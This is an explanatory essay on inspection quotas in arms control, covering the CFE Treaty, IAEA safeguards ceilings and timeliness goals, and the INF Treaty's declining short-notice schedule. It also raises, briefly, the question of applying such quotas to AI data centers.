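# Annual inspection quotas in arms control treaties, and whether they suit AI data centers

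## What an inspection quota is and what it has to settle

An inspection quota is a limit on the number of on-site inspections that a country must accept, or may carry out, in a set period, usually a year. Several of the arms control treaties that allow foreign inspectors into military or industrial sites contain one. Other rules accompany the quota and set how much warning inspectors give, how long they stay, what they may look at and which countries may send them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), arguments over verification are generally about the amount and type of monitoring or inspection. To set a quota, negotiators have to agree on a specific amount.

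These treaties deal with missiles, tanks, chemical plants and surveillance flights. A newer question is whether a yearly quota would also suit AI data centers, the buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The question is still hypothetical, because no treaty gives one country the right to inspect another's data centers.

### Why countries limit inspections at all

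A country under inspection is sovereign and has to agree to every element of the visit, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, pointed out. Governments have had several reasons to limit the number of visits.

Cost is the most obvious consideration in setting an inspection quota. Page's *Conventional Forces in Europe* (1990) records that in September 1989 NATO asked for verification "as inexpensive as possible, consistent with the needs of effective verification". The talks led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) of November 1990, which capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Under its *Protocol on Inspection*, a team had up to nine inspectors and a transport crew of up to ten. The inspecting country paid for travel to the border, and the host then supplied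 meals, beds, vehicles, medical care, an escort team and, at the larger sites, a helicopter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the verification rules in New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, differed from those of the 1991 START Treaty partly to save money and reduce complexity.

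For a long time, secrecy was the harder obstacle. Page notes that in the 1950s the Soviet Union consistently rejected on-site inspection as a cover for Western espionage. By 1990 both blocs had accepted inspections and were bargaining over what inspectors could see. Under the CFE rules, the host could shroud sensitive equipment and close off "sensitive points". It could also keep inspectors out of rooms that could be entered only through personnel doors no more than two metres wide, a reasonable limit when inspectors are looking for tanks, which would not fit through. In return, the escorts had to declare whether a shrouded object or closed area held any equipment covered by the treaty, and how much. In civilian industry, a chemical company may worry as much about exposing a production process as an army does about exposing a radar.

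Inspections also disrupt the base being visited, and a hostile neighbour could request them for that reason. The CFE Protocol therefore barred inspectors from interfering with activities at the site, limited them to 48 hours at a declared site and allowed only one team there at a time. No country had to accept more than half of its yearly quota of visits from any one other country.

Inspectors, however, need to deter cheating, though this doesn't require them to catch every violation. Page quotes Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, on the standard that American officials used, which was to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. One extra tank in a barn would not qualify. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, had already argued that flawless inspection was both unattainable and unnecessary, because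 a secret missile programme would have to escape notice at many points at once, in mines, machine shops and test ranges, while inspectors needed to succeed at only a few of them. His argument holds for large industrial efforts but is much weaker for a violation that fits inside one building.

### The terms

A country's *passive quota* is the number of inspections it must accept in the period, and its *active quota* is the number it may conduct. In a treaty between two countries, each one's active quota is the other's passive quota, but with twenty or thirty members, somebody has to decide who inspects whom.

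A *declared site* is a place that a country has listed as holding items covered by the treaty. CFE quotas instead counted *objects of verification*, which were military units or installations, such as tank regiments or storage depots, that held equipment limited by the treaty. A single base could contain several objects, and inspecting each one used up one inspection from the quota.

*Routine inspections* go to declared sites and need no suspicion to justify them. Under the CFE Treaty, the host could not refuse one and could delay it only for force majeure or because too many teams were already at work. A *challenge inspection* can go to a place the country has not declared. The CFE version covered any area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it accepted, the visit counted against both its challenge quota and its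 declared-site quota, so inspectors gave up a routine visit to follow up a suspicion.

*Notice time* is the warning the host gets, first that inspectors are coming and then which site they will inspect. CFE inspectors announced their arrival at least 36 hours ahead and named the site one to 16 hours after landing. The host then normally had to get them there within nine hours. So a government might know for two and a half days that a team was coming, while the commander of the chosen base had nine hours' warning or less. The shorter warning is the one that matters for a cheater who has something to move and could not have guessed the site earlier.

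### Four ways of fixing the rate

Negotiators have found four main ways to write the number.

- A *fixed national number* gives each country a flat total. New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported.
- A *percentage of declared objects* ties the total to what the country has listed. The CFE Treaty worked this way, with a long-run rate of 15% a year.
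- A *frequency rule* sets how often each facility receives a visit. Nobody negotiates the national total, which follows from the number and kind of facilities.
- A *ceiling on person-days* (man-days in older texts) limits inspection effort, meaning the amount of inspecting, and leaves the inspector to divide it into visits. NATO's 1989 proposal leaned in this direction and expressed its quota in days of presence.

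These rules can set the same quota when a treaty is signed and different quotas later. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, each with one object of verification, and later doubles the number of sites. The rates below are invented for the comparison, except that the person-day figure assumes CFE-sized teams of nine staying two days, or 18 person-days a visit.

| Rule | Visits a year, 100 sites | Visits a year, 200 sites |
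|---|---|---|
| Fixed number: 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Percentage: 15% of objects | 15 | 30 |
| Frequency: each site every second year | 50 | 100 |
| Ceiling: 270 person-days | 15 | 15 |

The 270 person-days in the last row would also allow 90 one-day visits by three people, which would work well for counting large objects in the open but poorly for going through records. Under a frequency rule, inspectors must visit every site, including the ones nobody worries about, and the host can predict the visits unless the exact dates stay secret. Under a percentage rule, the dispute is over what counts as one object, since a government that reports fewer, larger units has to accept fewer inspections.

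### The chance of finding a violation

How much does a given number of visits buy? Take N declared sites, of which v are in violation, and an inspector who picks n of them at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of different ways to choose n sites out of N. The selections that miss every violating site draw only on the other N − v sites, so they number C(N−v, n). The chance of visiting at least one violating site is therefore

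1 − C(N−v, n) / C(N, n).

With 100 sites and 15 visits a year, a single violating site has a 15% chance of a visit that year. If five sites are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one of them is about 56%. If a single violation stays at the same site and the inspector makes a new random draw each year, the chance of at least one visit rises from 15% in one year to about 48% over four years (1 − 0.85⁴).

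If one site out of 100 is in violation, inspectors need to visit 90 sites in a year to have a 90% chance of finding it. If five sites are in violation, 37 visits are enough for the same chance of finding at least one.

The same formula can help decide whether a quota should be a flat number or a percentage of sites. Suppose the country doubles to 200 sites but the quota stays at 15 visits. If the number of violating sites also doubles, from five to ten, the chance of detection hardly changes (55%). If it stays at five, the chance drops to 33%. A flat number is therefore adequate when a violation has to grow with the country's forces to matter militarily, but it becomes less effective as the list of sites grows if the dangerous amount of cheating is fixed.

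The American study *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) modeled inspections of the planned MX missile, with 200 permitted missiles hidden among 4,000 shelters. In the simplest scheme, the inspector picked at random from the 3,800 shelters that the owner declared empty. If those shelters held 120 illegal missiles, 20 visits had about a 48% chance of finding one. With only 20 illegal missiles, the formula gives about 10% for 20 visits and 41% for 100. Berinati and Henry thought that the chance of detecting such low levels of cheating was liable to be unacceptable even with 100 visits. They also calculated how much each scheme would reveal about the legal missiles, whose locations the shelters were meant to hide. One of the alternative schemes would have revealed the location of about one legal missile for every 20 shelters opened. Numerical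 estimates of the secrecy lost per inspection are rare.

All of these percentages rest on three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The choice of site must be unpredictable. CFE inspectors had to give their point of entry in the 36-hour notice, and each declared site was linked to particular points of entry, so the notice could help the host narrow down which sites might be inspected. Visiting 15 sites a year without ever repeating one raises the four-year chance of finding a stationary violation from 48% to 60%, but it also makes a site a safe place to hide something once it has been visited. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned of a more basic trick, in which the inspected side may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws. A government that leaves a site off the list removes it from N, and routine inspections will not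 reach it at any rate of inspection, which is the argument for challenge inspections.

The violation must also still be at the site when inspectors arrive, but tanks can be driven away after notice is given. Page describes one proposed remedy, a "continuity fence" of optical fibre strung along existing fencing, which would count the vehicles leaving a base after an inspection request.

Finally, a visit must reveal the violation. The Foreign Service Journal called on-site inspection a snapshot, and shrouds and closed rooms further limit what inspectors can see. If a visit to the right site has only a 50% chance of exposing the violation, the 15% in the first example becomes 7.5%. This correction may be minor for objects the size of a tank, but it could be the largest term in the calculation for anything that is small or leaves no visible trace. The formula provides no way to estimate its size.

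### Why an unused inspection can still deter

A low chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating if the consequences of getting caught are serious, and the possibility of an inspection may deter it even if no visit takes place. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks, told senators in 2010 that inspections would help deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies between its reports and the facts.

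*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) formalizes this logic by extending Dresher's early model. An inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected country can count the visits, so it always knows how many remain. Von Stengel proves that if the inspector commits in advance to deciding at random each period whether to inspect, the country's best response is to comply while any inspections remain and to violate once they have run out.

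In a simple example, an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful violation. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is 1/3 in the second period and 1 in the third. The overall chances of an inspection in the first, second and third periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A country that wants to violate twice waits until the inspection is over and violates in the periods that remain, which gives it an average of 3/4 of a violation, compared with two if there were no inspections. The inspector never catches a violation, so the entire benefit comes from the country holding back while the inspection is still available.

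So a treaty's record of clean inspections, or of quotas left partly unspent, is weak evidence that the inspections were pointless. The model also implies that an inspector should not use up the whole quota by March. Two of its assumptions favor the inspector, though. The first is that a visit during a violation always detects it. The second is that the inspector can convince the other side that it will inspect, even though it would rather not inspect a law-abiding country. CFE inspecting states had no randomizing device and decided for themselves where to go. In another respect the model is too pessimistic for most arms control, because its violations end within a single period, like the theft of a batch of nuclear material. A hidden tank regiment that appears in October, after the last inspection of the year, will probably still be there in January when the new quota opens.

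Deterrence also requires a government that can be deterred. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, found that the best verification design depends on how likely the other party is to be deterrable, and that the game-theoretic design is best when that probability is high enough. If a government will cheat whatever the odds of being caught, holding an inspection in reserve achieves nothing, and the inspector does better to use the quota to look for violations.

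## Nuclear safeguards from 1971: visiting rates set by facility and material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has worked since the early 1970s under rules that set no fixed number of visits per country, so its inspectors have no national quota from which to hold visits in reserve. How much inspection a country must accept depends on which nuclear facilities it has and the material they hold.

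The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called *safeguards*, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The terms come from a 1971 model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Safeguards resemble an audit more than a search for hidden weapons. A country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

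### Ceilings in person-days

A kilogram of plutonium matters far more to a bomb maker than a kilogram of natural uranium. The model agreement therefore converts all nuclear material into a common unit, the *effective kilogram*, as follows:

- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms;
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment;
- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, the weight times 0.0001;
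- for depleted uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, the weight times 0.00005.

Enrichment is the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235 or uranium-233. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4%, a common level for reactor fuel, counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. A tonne enriched to 90% counts as 810.

In the formulas, E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. Throughput means the amount that would leave the facility in a year at nominal capacity, so an operator cannot lower the ceiling by running the plant slowly.

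The IAEA may make at most one routine inspection a year at a facility with no more than five effective kilograms. Above that level, the 1972 text limits inspection effort, measured in man-days and man-years. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Even a visit lasting a small part of a day counts as a full man-day, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A man-year is 300 man-days.

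| Facility with more than 5 effective kilograms | Yearly ceiling in the text | In person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 1/6 man-year | 50 |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, but never below 1.5 man-years | 30 × √E, but never below 450 |
| Any other facility | 1/3 man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days | 100 + 0.4 × E |

For a plant that handles plutonium with E = 100, the formula gives 300 person-days (30 × √100). The ceiling for such a plant can't be lower than 1.5 man-years, or 450 person-days, so its ceiling is 450. This minimum applies whenever E is below 225. At E = 900, the formula gives 900 person-days (30 × √900), which is the ceiling. The larger plant has nine times as much plutonium as the smaller one, but its ceiling is only twice as high.

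The minimum of 450 person-days is the lowest value the ceiling can take, and the IAEA has no duty to use that many at any facility. It would still let one inspector work a shift at the plant every day of the year, with a second joining on 85 of those days. Keeping one inspector there around the clock takes three person-days a day, or 1,095 a year, which the formula allows once E passes about 1,330. The IAEA accepts that the permitted effort may in practice allow continuous inspection at facilities with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

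A factory that makes 500 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4% a year falls under the last row of the table. Its E is 800, so its ceiling is 100 + 320, or 420 person-days. A plutonium plant with the same E would have a ceiling of about 850.

A country's ceiling on inspection person-days is the sum of the ceilings for its facilities. Suppose it has ten reactors, two sealed stores, this fuel factory and a plutonium plant with E = 900. The ceilings are 500 person-days for the reactors, 100 for the stores, 420 for the fuel factory and 900 for the plutonium plant, which alone accounts for nearly half of the 1,920 total. If the country builds an eleventh reactor, the total rises by 50 without any new negotiation. The IAEA and the country can agree to change the figures, but only if the agency's Board of Governors finds the change reasonable.

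The rules are less clear on how freely inspectors may move effort between facilities. For reactors and stores, the model agreement sets a "maximum total" by allowing a sixth of a man-year for each one "in the State". This seems to be a shared total, which would let inspectors spend 80 days at one reactor and 20 at another. Another paragraph supports this reading by letting a government ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities. The IAEA's glossary, however, defines the maximum as the number of person-days allowable for a facility.

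These ceilings cover only routine inspections. If the IAEA considers a country's information inadequate, it can seek a *special inspection*, which may go to additional places. Unlike a CFE challenge inspection, a special inspection does not use up a routine visit. The IAEA must first consult the government, and it needs the government's agreement to visit the additional places unless the Board decides that action is essential and urgent.

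Routine inspection normally stays below the ceiling. The IAEA's model agreement requires the number, length and timing of inspections to be the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. It bases the actual amount on factors including the form of the material, the quality of the country's own accounting and how far its nuclear industry depends on other countries. The agency and the government then write an estimate for each facility into their detailed arrangements. A separate planning figure allows for expected shutdowns, and the IAEA adjusts the total to fit its inspection resources before assigning staff.

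### From a bomb's worth of material to a visiting rate

The ceilings limit inspection effort but do not set how often inspectors need to visit. That depends on the purpose of safeguards, which the model agreement defines as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The agreement does not quantify "timely" or "significant", so the IAEA set those numbers separately.

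A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before use in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Converting these amounts into effective kilograms helps explain the rule for small facilities.

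| Material | One significant quantity | In effective kilograms | Significant quantities in 5 effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 | 0.6 |
| Uranium at 90% | 25 kg of U-235 (27.8 kg of uranium) | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Uranium at 4% | 75 kg of U-235 (1,875 kg of uranium) | 3 | 1.7 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 | 5 |

A facility limited to one routine inspection a year can hold more than a bomb's worth of natural or slightly enriched uranium, but not of plutonium or uranium enriched to 90%. The limit is weaker when a country has several small facilities. Two laboratories with 5 kg of plutonium each hold more than a bomb's worth between them, and neither has to accept more than one routine inspection a year.

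The next figure is the *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA's deliberately pessimistic estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything it needs for the conversion, and has made and assembled the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA derived its *timeliness goals*, the target times for detecting a diversion, from these estimates. Its 2001 glossary listed three.

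| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same in pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20%, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The times in the third row are longer because the irradiated fuel is so radioactive that a country would have to process it chemically in a shielded plant before it could use the plutonium.

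The IAEA held that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but its goals fall at the slow end of each range or beyond it. The gap is widest for metal. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the next one. The pessimistic assumptions about preparation err in the opposite direction, since few governments would have built and tested every conversion line in secret. How far the two errors cancel out depends on the country, which a single goal for all countries cannot reflect. A similar goal for AI would require an equivalent of conversion time.

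Each goal determines a visiting rate. If inspectors rely on visits alone, they have to verify fresh plutonium every month, spent fuel every three months and low enriched uranium once a year. These visits are meant to detect *abrupt diversion*, in which a significant quantity disappears at once. An operator could also remove a few hundred grams at a time. To detect this, the IAEA has to calculate a material balance for a whole accounting period and measure what comes in and goes out. This is one reason a fuel factory can have a ceiling of 420 person-days even when its material has a goal of one year.

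The IAEA must also choose how thoroughly to check during each visit. Its inspectors draw random samples from lists of items, and the IAEA commonly sets the sample size to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a violation, which it labels low, medium and high. The real chance may be lower if the instruments fail to recognise a falsified item. If material stays missing and each visit has an independent 20% chance of revealing this, four visits have a 59% chance of finding the loss and twelve have a 93% chance. Frequent light checks could therefore give the same overall chance of detection as a few heavy ones, but they would be more likely to find the loss early.

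### How the goals differ from the ceilings

The IAEA sets its own timeliness goals, which are planning targets expressed in units of time. An inspection plan has to meet these goals without exceeding the ceilings on inspection effort in the IAEA's agreement with a government.

A reactor with spent fuel in its pond needs four visits a year to meet a three-month goal, and the ceiling of 50 person-days allows about 12 for each visit. A plutonium plant with the minimum ceiling gets about 37 person-days for each monthly visit. Both allowances look sufficient. The law clearly overrides the goal only at small facilities, because the IAEA cannot visit 5 kg of separated plutonium every month if the agreement allows only one routine inspection a year.

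If the agency misses a goal, the country has not necessarily violated anything, because the agency may have been short of staff. A government can refuse any visit above the ceiling, even one that the goal would justify.

Neither kind of rule gets inspectors in when a government refuses access. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That is around ten significant quantities of a material with a one-month timeliness goal. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's report to its Board (2026). In June 2026 the agency was still warning that it lacked the access it needed to verify nuclear material in Iran.

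### Visits at random and at short notice

A fixed monthly or quarterly schedule makes inspections predictable, and the notice rules in the IAEA's model agreement make them more so. For routine inspections, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other facilities. The agency also names the facility in this notice, unlike in the first CFE notice.

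In a week, a country could hide missing fuel by borrowing. If 20 fuel assemblies are missing from one plant, it can bring in 20 from another during the inspection, and inspectors will unknowingly count the same assemblies twice. It could also put dummy assemblies in place of the missing ones. The IAEA first responded to borrowing by inspecting several facilities at once or within a short period, but this takes a lot of inspectors.

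The drafters foresaw some of this, so the model agreement allows the IAEA to make a portion of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". But whenever practicable, the IAEA must tell the government in which general periods it expects to make announced and unannounced inspections, and it must make every effort to minimise practical difficulties for the operator.

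The IAEA developed the *short notice random inspection* for fuel factories. The operator sends information on receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, for example daily. Inspectors then arrive on a randomly chosen date with little warning and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared. Because the declaration comes first, the operator cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit. All domestic transfers of material are open to checking in this way, although inspectors see only some of them, and the IAEA notes that these visits may replace simultaneous inspections at fuel factories. The agency needs fewer visits, but operators have to report far more often.

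Uranium enrichment plants presented a harder problem because the design of their machines is secret. In a centrifuge plant, thousands of spinning cylinders, linked in rows called cascades, separate the isotopes. An operator who declares enrichment up to 5% could in principle produce uranium much closer to weapons grade. Inspectors need to enter the cascade hall to rule this out, but the owner wants to protect the design. Under an arrangement called *limited frequency unannounced access*, inspectors can enter the hall at short notice, look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals. Visits are limited to protect the owner's trade secrets, and how often they are allowed depends on the plant's design and operation.

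### Fewer visits for some countries

The effort formulas and the timeliness goals are both based on material that a country has declared. In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries with full safeguards agreements showed how much this approach left out. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led in 1997 to a model *additional protocol*, a supplementary agreement that a country may sign. The protocol requires the country to provide much more information, for example on nuclear research, manufacturing and exports, and lets inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material.

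These additional visits, called *complementary access*, have neither a quota nor a fixed frequency. Under the protocol, the IAEA must not verify the new information "mechanistically or systematically". The agency visits selected places to check for undeclared material, and other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another purpose.

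Wider access allowed the IAEA to reconsider how often it needed to visit declared facilities. The three-month goal for spent fuel assumes that a country might have a hidden plant ready to extract the plutonium. That assumption is much less plausible if the agency has looked across the whole country and found no indication of undeclared material or activities. Diverted fuel would then take longer to convert, because the country would have to build a plant first, so inspectors can visit less often. The IAEA's 2001 glossary therefore allowed longer timeliness goals for such countries.

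The agency must first draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA first did so in 1999, for one country. Countries with a broader conclusion can move to *integrated safeguards*, in which the agency combines its powers under both agreements and reduces routine inspection at certain facilities. At the end of 2021, integrated safeguards applied in 69 countries without nuclear weapons, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The reduction can end if the agency can no longer maintain the broader conclusion.

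Integrated safeguards began with standard approaches for each type of facility. Under the *State-level concept*, a term the IAEA first used in its safeguards report for 2004, officials instead plan inspections for the country as a whole. They use acquisition path analysis to map the technically plausible routes by which the country could acquire material for a weapon. One route runs from spent fuel in a reactor pond, through secret processing at a declared plant, to an undeclared workshop that makes plutonium metal. They then set a target for each step, such as a required probability of detection within a certain time, and decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect in order to meet it. A reactor can therefore receive more or fewer visits depending on what the country could do with its fuel.

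The earlier rules, the *Safeguards Criteria* that the IAEA wrote between 1988 and 1995, specified activities and frequencies for each type of facility. The agency based them on the premise that any country might be able to convert material for a weapon, whatever else was known about it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a study of safeguards culture, describe the changes since 1991 as a shift in the philosophy of verification as well as in inspectors' work, and judge that the changes greatly improved both effectiveness and efficiency. An outsider would find the efficiency claim easier to test, because inspections can be counted but nobody knows how many diversions the old system would have missed.

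### Is a different rate for each country discriminatory?

Two countries with identical reactors and identical fuel can now receive different numbers of visits, which critics consider discriminatory. Under a formula, a government can calculate its own limit and see that its neighbour's was calculated the same way. If officials in Vienna set the rate after weighing each country's circumstances, a government that receives more visits may suspect that its politics influenced the decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and extra inspections burden the industry that hosts them.

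The IAEA's reply begins with the law. According to a report that its Director General gave the Board in 2014, the State-level concept creates no new rights or obligations for either side and does not reinterpret the existing ones. The agency also says that it takes into account only six factors, all objective and based on factual information:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn for the country;
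- the country's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities;
- the capabilities of its national accounting system;
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as random inspections or remote data transmission;
- the country's cooperation with the IAEA;
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards in the country.

Acquisition path analysis, it adds, involves no judgement about whether a government intends to build a weapon.

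The legal part of the reply is strong. The model agreement already told the agency to consider the quality of a country's accounts, the promptness of its reports and the nature of its fuel cycle when deciding how much to inspect. It never required identical treatment below the ceilings, and the ceilings still follow the same formulas everywhere. The claim to objectivity is less convincing for the last two factors. An official can record that a report arrived 40 days late, but somebody has to decide how many extra visits the delay justifies. The IAEA also keeps its plan for each country internal. It consults the government about work at its facilities, but the government has little information for comparing its treatment with its neighbour's.

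Uniform rates also have a fairness problem, because they send inspectors wherever there is most material. A country with a large nuclear industry and decades of clean accounts therefore receives more visits than one with a small programme and a poor record. Whether uniform or country-specific rates seem fairer depends on whether equal treatment means the same number of visits for the same plant or the same standard of assurance for each country.

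### The current scale of inspection

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to its Safeguards Statement for that year. That is an average of a little over two activities per location, but the locations range from large fuel plants to laboratories with small amounts of material. The statement for 2025 went to the Board in 2026, and Australia's embassy and UN mission in Vienna asked for it to be published.

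In 2023, a year earlier, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on verification at facilities and other locations, Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency's standard count of calendar days in the field differs from the person-days in the effort formulas because it includes travel and rest, and covers checks of plant design and complementary access as well as inspections.

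Even so, 14,000 days over 1,300 locations averages about 11 days each, while the ceiling is 50 person-days for one reactor and at least 450 for a plutonium plant. The comparison is rough, because many locations are small enough to fall under the rule of one inspection a year. But it suggests the legal ceilings seldom limit the IAEA's work. Staff, money and the reduced rates under integrated safeguards probably matter more.

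Commenting on the 2024 statement, Aparo said that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards continue to grow, and that he expected the IAEA's workload to increase with them (*Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, Nuclear Engineering International). Each new reactor raises the permitted inspection effort by 50 person-days a year, but the IAEA still needs enough inspectors to carry it out.

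## The INF Treaty of 1987: a quota that declined over thirteen years

The IAEA's limits rise and fall with the amount of nuclear material in a country. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, used a simpler rule. It gave each country the same number of short-notice inspections a year and reduced that number twice, on dates set in advance.

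The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. NATO worried most about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach targets throughout Europe. Its American counterparts were the Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles that the United States had begun to base in Western Europe. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

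### What changed in 1987

Under earlier agreements on nuclear missiles, each side checked the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as *national technical means*. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, according to Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. The nearest precedent was the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which 35 countries agreed to let small teams of foreign officers inspect large military exercises. It limited countries in opposing alliances to one inspection each per year, and only five took place in 1987. In the first full year of the INF Treaty, the two superpowers together had the right to conduct more than 340 inspections.

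At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. By July 1987 it had also accepted, in principle, inspections of missile inventories and facilities. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, reports that most of that year's proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side.

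The United States moved in the opposite direction, scaling back its inspection plan after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted a total ban on these missiles in July 1987. At Reykjavik the two leaders had agreed that each country would keep 100 warheads on them. U.S. officials explained that a total ban would be much simpler to verify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Any missile an inspector finds under a ban is a violation, whereas under the Reykjavik terms the inspector would have had to work out whether it put the country over its limit.

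The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reports that in the last stage of the talks, negotiators were still discussing "suspect-site" inspections, at places suspected of hiding missiles. The final treaty allowed inspections only at specified locations. By the end of the talks, secrecy was an American concern as well as a Soviet one. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) told the Senate that the short-notice inspections were designed to protect American and allied forces not covered by the treaty, along with sensitive intelligence and defense facilities.

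The record explains where inspectors could go more fully than how often they could go. Neither the State Department's history of the talks nor Harahan's chapter on short-notice inspections gives a reason for the yearly numbers or reports what each side first proposed, so any reasoning behind the numbers has to be inferred from the schedule.

### The schedule

Article XI, as printed in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), allowed each country 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, when 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones were open to inspection, according to Harahan.

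| Period | Yearly quota for each side | Total for each side | Share of 130 Soviet sites visited per year | Share of 31 American sites visited per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 60 | 15% | 65% |
| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 75 | 12% | 48% |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 50 | 8% | 32% |

The percentages assume that inspectors use the whole quota and never visit a site twice in the same year. They are approximate, because the quota did not cover missile factories.

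Equal quotas produced very unequal coverage. If each side had chosen sites to inspect at random every year after June 1991, a given Soviet site would have had about a 64% chance of at least one visit over the next ten years, compared with over 99% for an American site. A percentage rule would have evened out the coverage, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept about four times as many inspections as the United States, so a flat number was easier to present as a fair exchange.

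Article XI also barred each superpower from using more than half of its yearly quota in any one *basing country*, meaning a third country where either side kept its missiles. These were Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany on the western side, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia on the eastern side. In the first three years, for example, when the quota was 20, Soviet inspectors could make at most ten short-notice visits a year to West Germany. The limit did not apply to the superpowers' own territory, so the United States could use its whole quota in the Soviet Union.

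### An inspection from notice to report

Harahan gives a timeline for a short-notice inspection. The inspecting country sent notice through a special communications centre 16 hours before its team of ten landed at an agreed entry point, such as Moscow or Washington. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site. The host then had nine hours to get the team there, which usually required a dedicated aircraft. The CFE Treaty later used the same nine-hour limit.

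Under the State Department's copy of the inspection rules, the host had one hour after hearing the name of the site to stop all missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving it. This limited what the host could move out during those nine hours. A single truck ready to drive might have got away in that first hour, but a whole missile unit probably could not have. On arrival, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and search any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

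At a still-active base, the escorts told the team how many missiles and launchers were there and handed over a diagram of their locations. The inspectors had 24 hours to check. Both sides could agree to an eight-hour extension, but no team received one in the first three years. Inspectors could enter buildings and open containers only if these were large enough to hold a missile, a missile stage, a launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty.

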